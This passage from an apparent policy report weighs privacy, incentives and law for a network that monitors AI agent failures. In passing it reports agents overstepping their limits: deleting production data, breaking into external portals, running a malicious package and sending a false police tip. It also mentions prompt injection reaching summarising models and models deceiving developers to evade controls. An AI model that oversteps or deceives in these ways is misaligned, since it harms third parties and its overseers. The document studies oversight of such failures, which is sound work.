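Passive collection's clearest advantage is that it costs less. With the detectors assumed earlier, sentinel sites would spend about 1,700 hours a month reviewing flags to confirm 60 failures, or 28 hours per failure, before counting set-up and audits. Whether that is too much depends on what the findings lead to. The CDC describes a 1983 programme in Kentucky that spent $4,299 on asking doctors about hepatitis A. It found nine extra cases, and treating those patients' contacts prevented an estimated seven more, at about $600 per case prevented. The pilot should therefore record every change that a company or supplier makes because of a report.

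Under the CDC's guidelines, an evaluation can recommend closing a system down. The organisers should agree before the pilot begins on which results would lead them to close the network. If the open form and the public search together found most of the confirmed failures, and found them sooner, 28 hours of review per failure would be hard to justify.

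## Protecting users, third parties and participating companies

Audits like those in the pilot would let outside reviewers read companies' traces. A trace can contain almost anything an agent handled, such as a customer's complaint about a medical bill, an employee's password or another company's draft contract. How much of this data has to leave the company depends on which questions the network is meant to answer.

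### Whose information is in a trace

Customers and employees appear in traces because they gave the agent instructions or because it worked on their records. Most would want that information to stay private, and few would expect it to reach a monitoring network.

An agent can also affect people who have never dealt with the deployer, such as the software maintainer whom an agent attacked by name, or the owners of the fifteen systems that ran Claude's malicious package. They have an interest in both privacy and finding out what happened. If a site removes their identities before it reports an incident, the network cannot warn them, so the site has to warn them itself.

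A participating company's traces also contain confidential information about the company itself, including how often its agents fail, what it is working on and where its security is weak. An attacker who read the PocketOS trace before the company fixed its permissions would have learned that a token used in staging also worked in production.

A deployer can agree to expose its own failures, but it can't consent for a customer who complains about a medical bill. That customer's consent would not cover a relative mentioned in the complaint.

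### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information that relates to an identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous data, so its reach depends on what counts as anonymous. The current guide is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators.

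A deployer needs a legal basis for sharing personal data, such as consent from the people concerned or a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on them. Anonymising the data first also requires a legal basis, because it involves processing personal data. Health information and other sensitive categories of data require a further exemption.

The deployer must also tell people which parties will receive their data. In *EDPS v SRB*, an EU body argued that it did not owe people this information if the data were anonymous for the recipient. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed, because the data were personal in the body's own hands when it collected them. A deployer should therefore mention the network in its privacy notice before its agents start handling customers' data, because telling customers after an incident would be too late. The GDPR has a separate notice rule for people whose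 details a company obtained indirectly, for example from an email its agent read. That rule has an exception where informing them would take disproportionate effort.

The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. If a hospital gives an independent institute patient records that don't identify anyone by themselves, the EDPB judges whether the records are anonymous by asking if the institute could identify the patients. If an agency analyses customer records on a retailer's behalf, the test is whether the retailer could identify the customers. A network host that only processed data on its members' behalf would therefore hold personal data whenever the member that sent the data could identify the people in it.

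Data count as safely anonymous if no combination of details is unique to one person, nobody can match the data with information about the same person elsewhere, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual. Data that fail any of these tests need further analysis but are not automatically personal. A contract that forbids the host from identifying anyone can support technical protection but not replace it, because the parties might revise or ignore it.

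It isn't always clear which company has these duties. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, holds organisations responsible for the agents they deploy, but it lists the division of responsibility along the supply chain as one of the new risks of agentic AI. Another risk it lists is that agents may process more personal information than their task requires.

The EU is also considering amendments to the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October to keep the existing definition of personal data. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

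### Full and redacted traces

A full trace is the best evidence of why an agent failed, but it exposes information about everyone who appears in it. Storing a copy outside the company gives hackers another place to steal it from and opposing lawyers another place to request it from.

Redaction removes names, account numbers, passwords and similar details before the trace leaves the company. Simple software can find details with a fixed format, such as email addresses, but finding the rest takes a person or a language model, and models miss a lot. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had several models summarise 100 invented medical conversations with instructions to leave out identifying information. With Claude Haiku 3, a small and fairly old model, about a fifth of the summaries still contained the person's age, and about half contained the gender or the disease.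 A newer model would probably do better. None of these facts identifies anyone alone, but together they might.

Removing every name may not make a trace anonymous. The EDPB warns that the more details a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique, and a coding agent's trace can contain hundreds of tool calls. If the agent changed an open-source project, the times of its changes are public, so anyone with the redacted trace could match them to its timestamps.

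Redaction can also destroy evidence. If PocketOS had blacked out every system name, an analyst could not have seen that the agent was working in staging when it deleted production data. Replacing the names with consistent labels, such as "system A" and "system B", would preserve that fact.

### Summaries grouped into clusters

Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude without employees reading their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four layers of protection:

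1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private information.
2. Software groups similar answers into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private information.
4. Another check by a model removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.

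In an audit of 5,000 conversations, none of Clio's final clusters contained private information, which included anything that could identify a small organisation, such as a business with 15 employees. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 19,476 invented conversations, it put 94% of them in the right broad category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, the example network could process its 10 million monthly tasks for about $4,900, although agent traces are often much longer than chats and would cost more.

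Outside researchers have since used the system. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. METR's set came from Claude Code. The researchers saw only the grouped results. Anthropic's *Appendix* (2026) to the announcement reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from these results and failed, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept phrases particular to that project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

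The pilot excluded business customers, so it is only indirect evidence about the companies that would join a sentinel network. But Anthropic does count linking an identifiable organisation to a non-public activity as a harm to guard against.

Annamalai and colleagues are less confident in this kind of protection. They ran a local copy of Clio and found that an outsider who knew a few facts about a person, and could plant conversations in the data, could sometimes recover that person's diagnosis. The attack worked on far fewer people in larger datasets, but still on some. Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but impractical, partly because outsiders learn the sampling dates only after a study. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial audit did not test such an attack. A sentinel network would have less protection than Anthropic, since its members would know the reporting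 schedule. Agents also read emails and web pages that strangers wrote, and any hostile instructions in them would reach the model that summarises the traces.

Clusters also hide rare events, which is a bigger drawback for tracking failures. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. An average member of the example network has one serious failure every two months, too few to form a cluster at that site. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it removes the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check. The results can then be traced to individual accounts, and only a few authorised staff can see them.

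Clusters are also a poor way to measure how often something happens. Anthropic warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however minor, and that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. It recommends fixed categories for measuring frequency and clusters for understanding what those categories contain. A badly worded question can produce misleading clusters, and Anthropic found such errors hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. A network could use clusters to get ideas for new case definitions, but not to calculate failure rates.

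### Counts only

A site could send only monthly counts, such as 50,000 tasks and one unwanted deletion. These counts seldom reveal anything about a particular person, so this approach protects customers and outsiders well, though it protects the company less.

In an example from the EDPB, a company publishes the total pay of its six engineers, €550,000, and an internal report gives the total for five of them, €480,000. Anyone with both figures knows that the sixth earns €70,000. In the same way, if a network reported nine failures at its three banks, two of the banks could share their counts with each other and work out the third's. A total of zero would reveal all three counts. The network could refuse to publish totals for fewer than, say, five members, but even a total for five reveals a lot if one of them does nearly all the work.

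Records of individual failures are more likely than counts to reveal who was involved. Anyone who had read Crane's post could recognise a record of a 30-hour outage caused by a deletion through Railway's API, even if the record left out the company's name. The host could receive such records in confidence and publish only counts.

Counts can show that deletions have doubled, but not why. If a new kind of failure were discovered in June, the counts from May would not help investigate it.

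### Sending questions to the data

Analysts can ask new questions about old records by sending queries to the organisations that hold them, so the records stay where they are. The FDA's Sentinel System, which grew out of the pilot that produced the first dabigatran figures, works this way. It links the databases of health insurers and care organisations, which it calls Data Partners. Despite its name, it does not rely on a sample of clinics that report cases.

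According to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*, each partner keeps its own billing and health records and controls who can see them. It converts a copy into the *common data model*, a shared format for facts such as diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions, and removes or masks information that directly identifies patients. When the FDA has a question, an operations centre writes one program and sends it to the partners. They run it on their own computers and return de-identified results.

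Every update goes through three levels of checks. A program tests whether anything is missing and whether the tables agree. Staff at the operations centre then compare the results with the previous update and ask the partner about anything odd. An AI network would need the same checks, because a site that renamed a field after a software update might otherwise appear to have stopped having failures.

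Sentinel shows that the design can work on a very large scale. In October 2025, it was adding new data on 138.7 million people (Sentinel Initiative, 2025). 123 drug studies since 2016 have contributed to the FDA's regulatory actions or discussions (Sentinel Initiative, *What's Happening with Sentinel*).

The database also has limits that an AI network would share. It has 541.5 million patient identifiers, but some people appear more than once because a person who changes health plan may get a new identifier. An AI network that ran queries separately at each member's site could likewise count a failure twice if two members' agents had caused it together. The data also arrive slowly. In October 2025, the figures for 2024 were probably incomplete, and those for 2023 may have been too.

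Billing codes also omit much of what doctors write in patients' notes. *The FDA Sentinel Real World Evidence Data Enterprise (RWE-DE)* describes an extension that adds electronic health records for about 25 million people. For 4.5 million of them, it includes a standard way of storing free-text notes so researchers can retrieve them when needed. Sentinel could not previously use such notes efficiently in large volumes, according to BWH Clinical & Research News' *Research Spotlight* (2024).

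Free text would be a problem for an AI network from the start because it makes up much of a trace. Suppose that after the PocketOS deletion, analysts wanted to know how often agents had deleted storage after a credential error. A simple program could find that sequence of tool calls in traces from the past three months, but each site would need a person or a language model to judge whether the user had wanted the deletion. If the sites used different models, some of the differences in their results would come from those models rather than the agents.

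Each site should also be able to inspect a query before running it, since a badly designed query could return a customer's details. Analysts would have to trust the site's answer or ask to see a few of the traces behind it.

### Hiding each member's count

Members may not want even the host to know how often their agents fail. *Secure aggregation* lets the host calculate a total without seeing any member's count. In a simple version, each pair of members agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose A and B share 31, A and C share 58, and B and C share 12.

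| Member | True count | Random numbers | What the host receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +31, +58 | 93 |
| B | 0 | −31, +12 | −19 |
| C | 7 | −58, −12 | −63 |
| Total | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The random numbers cancel, so the host gets the right total. If C fails to report, they no longer cancel and the host gets 74, so practical versions include a way to recover from missing members.

The host also can no longer check individual returns. If C typed 70 instead of 7, the total would jump and nobody could tell where the error was. The host couldn't distinguish a fault at one site from a fault at many, either, unless every site also sent a masked 1 or 0 to show whether it had any failures.

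Even with secure aggregation, the total can reveal a company's count. A and B could subtract their own counts from 11 and learn that C had 7 failures. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, limits this leakage by adding random noise to the published result. It guarantees that adding or removing one unit of data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The unit can be an event, a person or a whole company. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and at ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7.

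A common method draws the noise from the *Laplace distribution*, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. For a count, the required scale is:

noise scale = maximum contribution ÷ ε

The maximum contribution is the most that one unit can add to the count. The standard deviation of the noise is √2, or about 1.4, times the scale. Suppose a network has counted 100 failures and no deployer can contribute more than 50. At ε = 1:

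| What the noise hides | Maximum contribution | Noise scale | Standard deviation | Range of 95% of published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One event | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 97 to 103 |
| One deployer | 50 | 50 | 71 | −50 to 250 |

Adding enough noise to hide a single event barely reduces the count's accuracy, but it does little for a company that wants to hide that it had 40 failures. The noise needed to hide all of a company's failures would make the count nearly useless, because even a doubling from 100 to 200 would be hard to distinguish from noise.

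The noise depends on the largest possible contribution from one member, so it stays the same as the network grows and matters less in a big one. If 20 members have 100 failures between them, 2,000 similar members would have about 10,000, and a standard deviation of 71 would be less than 1% of that. The organisers of a small network could instead count at most five failures per member, which would reduce the standard deviation to about 7. But a member that suddenly had 50 failures would then add only five to the total, which would leave out most of the surge the network is meant to detect.

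Repeated reports make the problem worse, because each one reveals a little more about the same members. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up. To keep the total for a year at 1, the network would have to publish each of its 12 monthly counts at ε = 1/12, and the standard deviation of the noise needed to hide a deployer would rise to about 850.

Differential privacy is also difficult to combine with written summaries, which is why Tamkin and colleagues did not use it in Clio. *Urania* (2025) proposes a similar system with a formal privacy guarantee that does not depend on how well the language model behaves. The model extracts keywords from conversations, and the system then uses differentially private methods to form clusters and release counts. An analyst would learn less about why an agent failed from keywords than from a summary.

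A network of a few dozen companies can therefore rarely conceal a member by noise alone. It also needs contracts and a host that members trust to see their individual counts. The contracts could name the analysts with access, ban the use of the data for sales or public rankings, and set a date for deletion. Anthropic's agreements with its outside researchers are a useful model for the rules on publication. Anthropic could review the researchers' work for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people misuse Claude, but it could not block findings for being inconvenient. Contracts suit commercial secrets because the companies signing the contracts own the secrets. Customers and outsiders are not parties to the contracts, so their protection should depend mainly on keeping their data at each company's site.

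### Routine counts, with traces on request

No single option provides both good privacy and enough detail to explain a failure. The PocketOS deletion shows how quickly the detail disappears.

| What leaves the site | What analysts could learn about the deletion |
|---|---|
| Full trace | The instruction, the credential error, what the model wrote and the deletion call |
| Redacted trace | The same sequence, if consistent labels still separate staging from production |
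| Cluster summaries | Probably nothing, unless many agents had done something similar |
| Counts only | One unwanted deletion that month, but not its cause |
| Answers to a query | How many agents at other sites deleted storage after a credential error |

A two-tier design would use the least revealing options for routine work and full traces only when a failure needs explaining. In the first tier, every site sends monthly counts of tasks, tool calls, failures and near misses, divided by model and type of task, and answers occasional queries. In the second, the host can request the full traces of particular tasks after a serious event or an alarm. The members would agree in advance on what justifies a request. A request could then work like this:

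1. The site preserves the trace and warns anyone whom the failure has put at risk.
2. The host names the tasks it wants to examine and explains why.
3. The site removes passwords and personal details that have no bearing on the cause, and replaces the names of people and systems with consistent labels.
4. A few named analysts read the trace on a system that does not let them copy it.
5. The host shares what it has learned without naming the company, and deletes the trace on an agreed date.

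If the host of the example network requested traces for one in ten of the 60 failures it confirms each month, six out of 10 million traces would leave the sites. This would be much easier to justify under data protection law than storing every trace centrally, although each of the six would still need a legal basis.

The weakness is that the first tier largely determines what gets a closer look, so a failure that no detector flags would never lead to a request. Sites would still need their random audits and the rule for forwarding odd traces, and the organisers should count forwarded traces as part of the second tier.

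Sites also have to keep traces long enough for the host to ask for them. Google did not disclose Gemini's May breaches until September, so a site that deleted its traces after 90 days would have had none left from the time of the breaches. Keeping every trace for a year would solve this but give a hacker four times as much to steal, and the GDPR forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it. A site could keep the traces of flagged tasks and a random sample of the others for a year and delete the rest after 90 days. However, it would lose most of the evidence about any failure that its detectors missed and that came to light after 90 days.

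## Why companies would join and what keeps them reporting honestly

A company that joins a sentinel network pays to search its own traces and reports its mistakes to others, even if most of the traces never leave its site. It could get much of the benefit without joining.

### One company's decision

An average member of the example network would spend about 8 hours a month reviewing flags and 17 hours auditing risky tasks. That is 300 hours a year, or $30,000 at $100 an hour. The other amounts in this table are invented.

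| Per year | Company joins | Company stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Published warnings and advice | +$60,000 | +$60,000 |
| Comparison with peers, help with its own failures | +$50,000 | 0 |
| Staff | −$30,000 | 0 |
| Engineering | −$40,000 | 0 |
| Expected loss from leaks, lawsuits and regulators | −$30,000 | 0 |
| Net | +$10,000 | +$60,000 |

The expected loss here is $30,000 a year, based on a 1% annual chance of losing $3 million because a record leaks or ends up in court. Candid reports carry this risk because they may describe what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor (Hoefer).

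If every company joins, each is $10,000 better off than with no network. But each would gain another $50,000 by *free riding*, or staying out while the others did the work, because one departure among 200 hardly changes the published warnings. If every company did this, there would be no network and no warnings.

The published warnings are worth the same in both columns, so they don't affect the decision. A company that considers only its own interest will join if:

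members-only benefits > staff + engineering + (chance of a loss × size of the loss)

In the example, that is $50,000 against $100,000. A safe harbour that removed the whole expected loss would still leave a gap of $20,000.

Lower insurance premiums could give companies a reason to join. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident data, so an insurer might offer a discount to companies that keep good records. Large customers could also require their suppliers to join, and a supplier that refused would lose the contract. No insurer appears to offer such a discount for AI agents yet, and no large customer appears to require membership.

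A company can search its own traces without telling anyone, so finding its own failures sooner is not a reason to join. Much of the engineering cost is the same for small and large firms, but large firms have more failures to prevent. Joining is therefore more worthwhile for large deployers, which are already likely to dominate a volunteer network.

The organisers could make membership more attractive by sharing warnings only with members, but that would defeat much of the network's purpose. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of the ILOVEYOU computer virus in May 2000. An information-sharing group for financial companies knew about the virus hours before the US government did, but did not directly alert the agencies concerned. The virus caused billions of dollars in damage. Comparisons with peers are a better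 members-only benefit, because outsiders lose little safety without them.

### Joining without looking hard

Each member also decides how hard to search. Every failure that a reviewer confirms takes time and creates a document that might come out in a lawsuit. If a member let its detectors slip from catching 60% of failures to catching 20%, it would report a third as many and look three times safer than equally reliable peers. An insurer that gave discounts for low reported failure rates would reward members for searching less.

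The network could not identify such a member from report counts alone. An average member has six serious failures a year and, at 60% sensitivity, would report 3.6 of them on average. If failures are independent, about 13% of diligent members (around 25 of the 200) would report one or none in a given year by chance.

Planted failures work better: the host could send every site 20 traces with known failures, mixed in with ordinary traces. A site that detects 60% of failures has a 98% chance of catching at least eight, compared with 3% for a site that detects 20%. Insurers could then give discounts to members that pass the test, however many real failures they report. Sites must not be able to recognise the planted traces, or they could tune their detectors to them.

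*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. A network of deployers could return the deposit to sites that pass the planted test. But a deposit would make joining harder for small companies, and the example network already has trouble attracting members.

### What NASA offers pilots

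On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme the following year. In 1976 it had NASA receive the reports instead, because pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has run ever since.

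In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes flying into restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Nothing bad happened, but the same misunderstanding could have caused a collision on another day. Accascina reported the incident to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone and no commercial interest in the outcome.

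NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before a report enters the public database. In return for reporting, the pilot gets limited immunity. Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, the FAA will not fine pilots or suspend their licences if they meet four conditions:

- They sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
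- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

The FAA can still record that a violation took place. NASA also forwards reports of crimes and accidents, with names attached, to the authorities.

The system has received roughly 100,000 reports a year in recent years, but they can't show how often anything happens, and NASA warns against using them that way. Nobody knows what share of pilots' mistakes lead to a report, and a pilot who suspects that a controller noticed a mistake has more reason to report it. Two pilots and a controller may also report the same event. A sentinel network would have the same problem if it copied NASA's confidentiality but didn't also measure exposure and actively search for failures.

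The immunity may also be less attractive to AI companies than to pilots. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, pointed out that air traffic controllers can see what aircraft do without a report. Pilots value a waiver of penalties because the FAA may find out about a violation anyway. When an agent deletes the wrong table inside a company, the regulator usually won't find out, so the company is safer keeping quiet than reporting under a partial promise of immunity. Safe harbours would work better if companies expected audits, or if suppliers could detect some failures independently.

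### A government exchange that shrank

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) programme offered legal protection and charged no fees, yet most of its participants left. The cybersecurity agency CISA set it up in 2016 so that companies and public bodies could automatically exchange *cyber threat indicators*, which are technical clues to an attack, such as the internet addresses that hackers use.

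The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures. The right-hand column also includes defensive measures, such as ways to block an attack.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
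| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

In 2024, the inspector general investigated the decline. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, CISA had no strategy for recruiting or keeping organisations that would supply data. It stopped promoting the programme in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organisation discovered AIS only through its own research. Volume fell 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped sharing, citing unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system.

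The pause in promotion can't have caused most of the losses, because participation had already halved in 2021. Low quality may have contributed, since a company has little reason to stay connected to a feed that isn't very useful to it. In an earlier review of 2019 and 2020, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress improving the overall quality of the threat information, even as participation grew.

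Participation and volume hardly moved together. In 2021 participation fell by half and volume by only 18%, while in 2022 participation fell by a tenth and volume by 92%. The recovery in 2024 was mostly due to one cybersecurity company that joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. Without that company's indicators, the year's total would have been at most about 2.3 million. Someone using the raw totals to measure hacking would have concluded that attacks almost stopped in 2022 and resumed two years later.

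Those figures also suggest free riding among members. The other contributors together supplied only 11% of the open collection, but every participant could use all of it. Some participants may have had nothing to share. When the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, only 10 replied, all private companies. They found AIS useful, but participants that reply to such a request are probably more engaged than those that don't.

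Fear of lawsuits probably does not explain why participants left, because the legal protections remained in force throughout. A safe harbour lowers the legal risk of sharing but adds no benefit. NASA gives its waiver only to people who file a report, whereas AIS gave its data even to participants that sent nothing. A sentinel network could follow NASA's example and show peer comparisons only to sites that had sent complete returns that quarter.

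### Whether a sharing culture is enough

SAFE, the draft exchange for AI security incidents, has no formal safe harbour. Its drafters expect companies to take part anyway, because security staff are already used to sharing information about attacks. Axios quotes Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, as saying that there has been "very little pushback" and that people want to share.

That is weak evidence, because a company risks almost nothing by supporting a draft. Better evidence will come when a member's lawyers review its first report. Threat sharing also mostly concerns what attackers do. A bank that passes on a hacker's internet address reveals little about its own competence, but a report that its agent emailed customer records to the wrong person is close to an admission of fault.

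Critics who compare SAFE with aviation think it copies only part of NASA's reporting system. Accascina supports the proposal but notes that it has no equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial stake. Governments would observe SAFE but not control it. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* adds that SAFE has no independent body to hold the data and offers no immunity from enforcement, so companies can be expected to stay silent out of self-interest.

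The drafters can point to disclosures companies have made without a safe harbour. Hoefer describes how Anthropic told the US government that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. Other disclosures came late or under pressure. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google told the public about Gemini's break-ins only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

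Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the alliance behind SAFE. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, says the reason is unclear, so their absence is not evidence that they feared the legal risk. All three have since signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits. Muncaster also quotes Kevin Kirkwood, a security chief at Exabeam, who wants agreed rules on liability when an agent exceeds its scope. Without such rules, a deployer can't tell how the loss would be split between it and the developer, which makes the expected cost of reporting hard to estimate.

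### Legal protection that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects AIS participants and other companies that share threat indicators with the federal government or each other, including from antitrust claims. It is often called CISA 2015, though it didn't create the agency CISA. CNAS explains that the public cannot obtain the shared information through freedom of information requests and that regulators cannot use it against the company that shared it. Sharing through designated government channels brings stronger protection against lawsuits.

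The protection expired in September 2025, and Congress took more than six weeks to restore it. It lapsed again briefly at the end of January 2026. Since then it has depended on short extensions, the latest of which ends on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul has blocked any long renewal that does not limit how the government deals with social media companies.

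This uncertainty partly tests the drafters' bet. A CNAS article quotes a congressional staffer's estimate that letting the law expire could cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90%. Michael Daniel, who co-wrote the article, heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share such information. But in October he told Roll Call that without a long-term extension there had not been "too much change" in sharing, though the law's uncertain status had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting.

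Protections were in force for most of that time, so Daniel's experience doesn't show what would happen without them. But it suggests that companies with established relationships will tolerate legal uncertainty better than newcomers. This is a problem for a network of AI deployers, because all its members would be newcomers at the start.

Even if Congress renewed the act permanently, it might not cover many agent failures. Congress wrote the act with attackers in mind, and nobody attacked PocketOS. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share but would benefit from an update. CNAS adds that companies don't know which AI issues fall under the act, and that the government's most recent guidance on it does not mention AI. The act's protection against lawsuits covers only claims about sharing information, so a customer whose data an agent had deleted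 could still sue over the deletion.

The government has been slow to build a channel for AI. The White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. ISACs usually serve one industry, such as banking, and this would be the first for a technology. In February 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that a draft memo was still circulating among agencies and that there was no timetable. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called the effort an "ongoing policy dialogue" (Nextgov/FCW, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened by early December.

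Two other federal groups have some of the same aims. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that in July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about security vulnerabilities. The Department of Homeland Security has also revived a forum for operators of critical infrastructure, but without the legal protections that its predecessor offered. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the organization's security chief, Errol Weiss, says industry leaders relied on those protections to speak candidly. None of these groups is designed to count ordinary agent failures.

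### What the law already requires

Requiring companies to take part would solve the free-rider problem by making every company bear the cost, and it would remove much of the bias that comes from relying on volunteers. Existing laws do neither for deployers because they focus on the companies that build the most powerful models.

| Rule | Who must report | Are deployers covered? | Are near misses covered? |
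|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | No | Mostly not |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | No | Mostly not |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, in practice from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Yes, through a linked duty | No |
| White House process, October 2026 | AI developers | No | Only in separate voluntary guidance |

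SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident require actual harm. An exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Members of the public can also send reports to the state, so a deployer may report an incident but does not have to. Fischer and Presta write that New York's law and a similar one in Illinois will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. They add that none of the agent breakouts so far has clearly met that definition.

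The EU imposes two separate reporting duties. One, in Article 55 of the AI Act, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The office judged OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in insufficient and opened an investigation. It's unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. The act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and the break-in arguably had none of them. The European Commission says cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding.

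Article 73 is closer to what a sentinel network needs, because it covers AI systems in everyday use. It requires providers of systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or 10 if somebody has died. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies such an incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring agent can count as the provider too. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Even then, the rules probably won't cover the PocketOS deletion, because software maintenance is not on the high-risk list.

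The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Fischer and Presta, writing at the end of November, found no federal law that clearly requires such reports, so the demand depends on political pressure. Guidance that three agencies issued in November covers near misses, which it defines as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. But Johnson (2026) notes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance is voluntary.

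### Changing the mandatory rules

In September, the research organisation GovAI published a brief by Zaheed Kara on how US states and the EU could close these gaps. Kara recommends extending the mandatory rules to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, and developers would have to preserve specified data, plan repairs and share lessons. Investigators would need a more reliable way to tell whose agent was responsible. Kara also recommends that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

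Under these rules, the gap in California's reporting requirements could no longer exclude the Hugging Face break-in. But none of the seven recommendations extends the duty to deployers, so everyday failures at companies like PocketOS would remain outside the system. The brief's summary also doesn't mention exposure, which is needed to calculate a failure rate even when reports are complete.

A law could also require companies to disclose how much they use agents, as California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report mileage. Every deployer above some volume would report its number of tasks and serious failures each year. The regulator could then calculate failure rates even for firms that would never volunteer, but it would have to define a task, and thousands of companies would have to file.

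Mandatory reporting is much less effective at making companies look for incidents. SB 53's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that discovers one late can still report it on time. Hoefer describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. Police complained of a delay of roughly two months, most of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A deadline that runs only from discovery would not count those weeks, and would most benefit a company that never looked. Mandatory reporting therefore needs the same audits and planted failures as a voluntary network.

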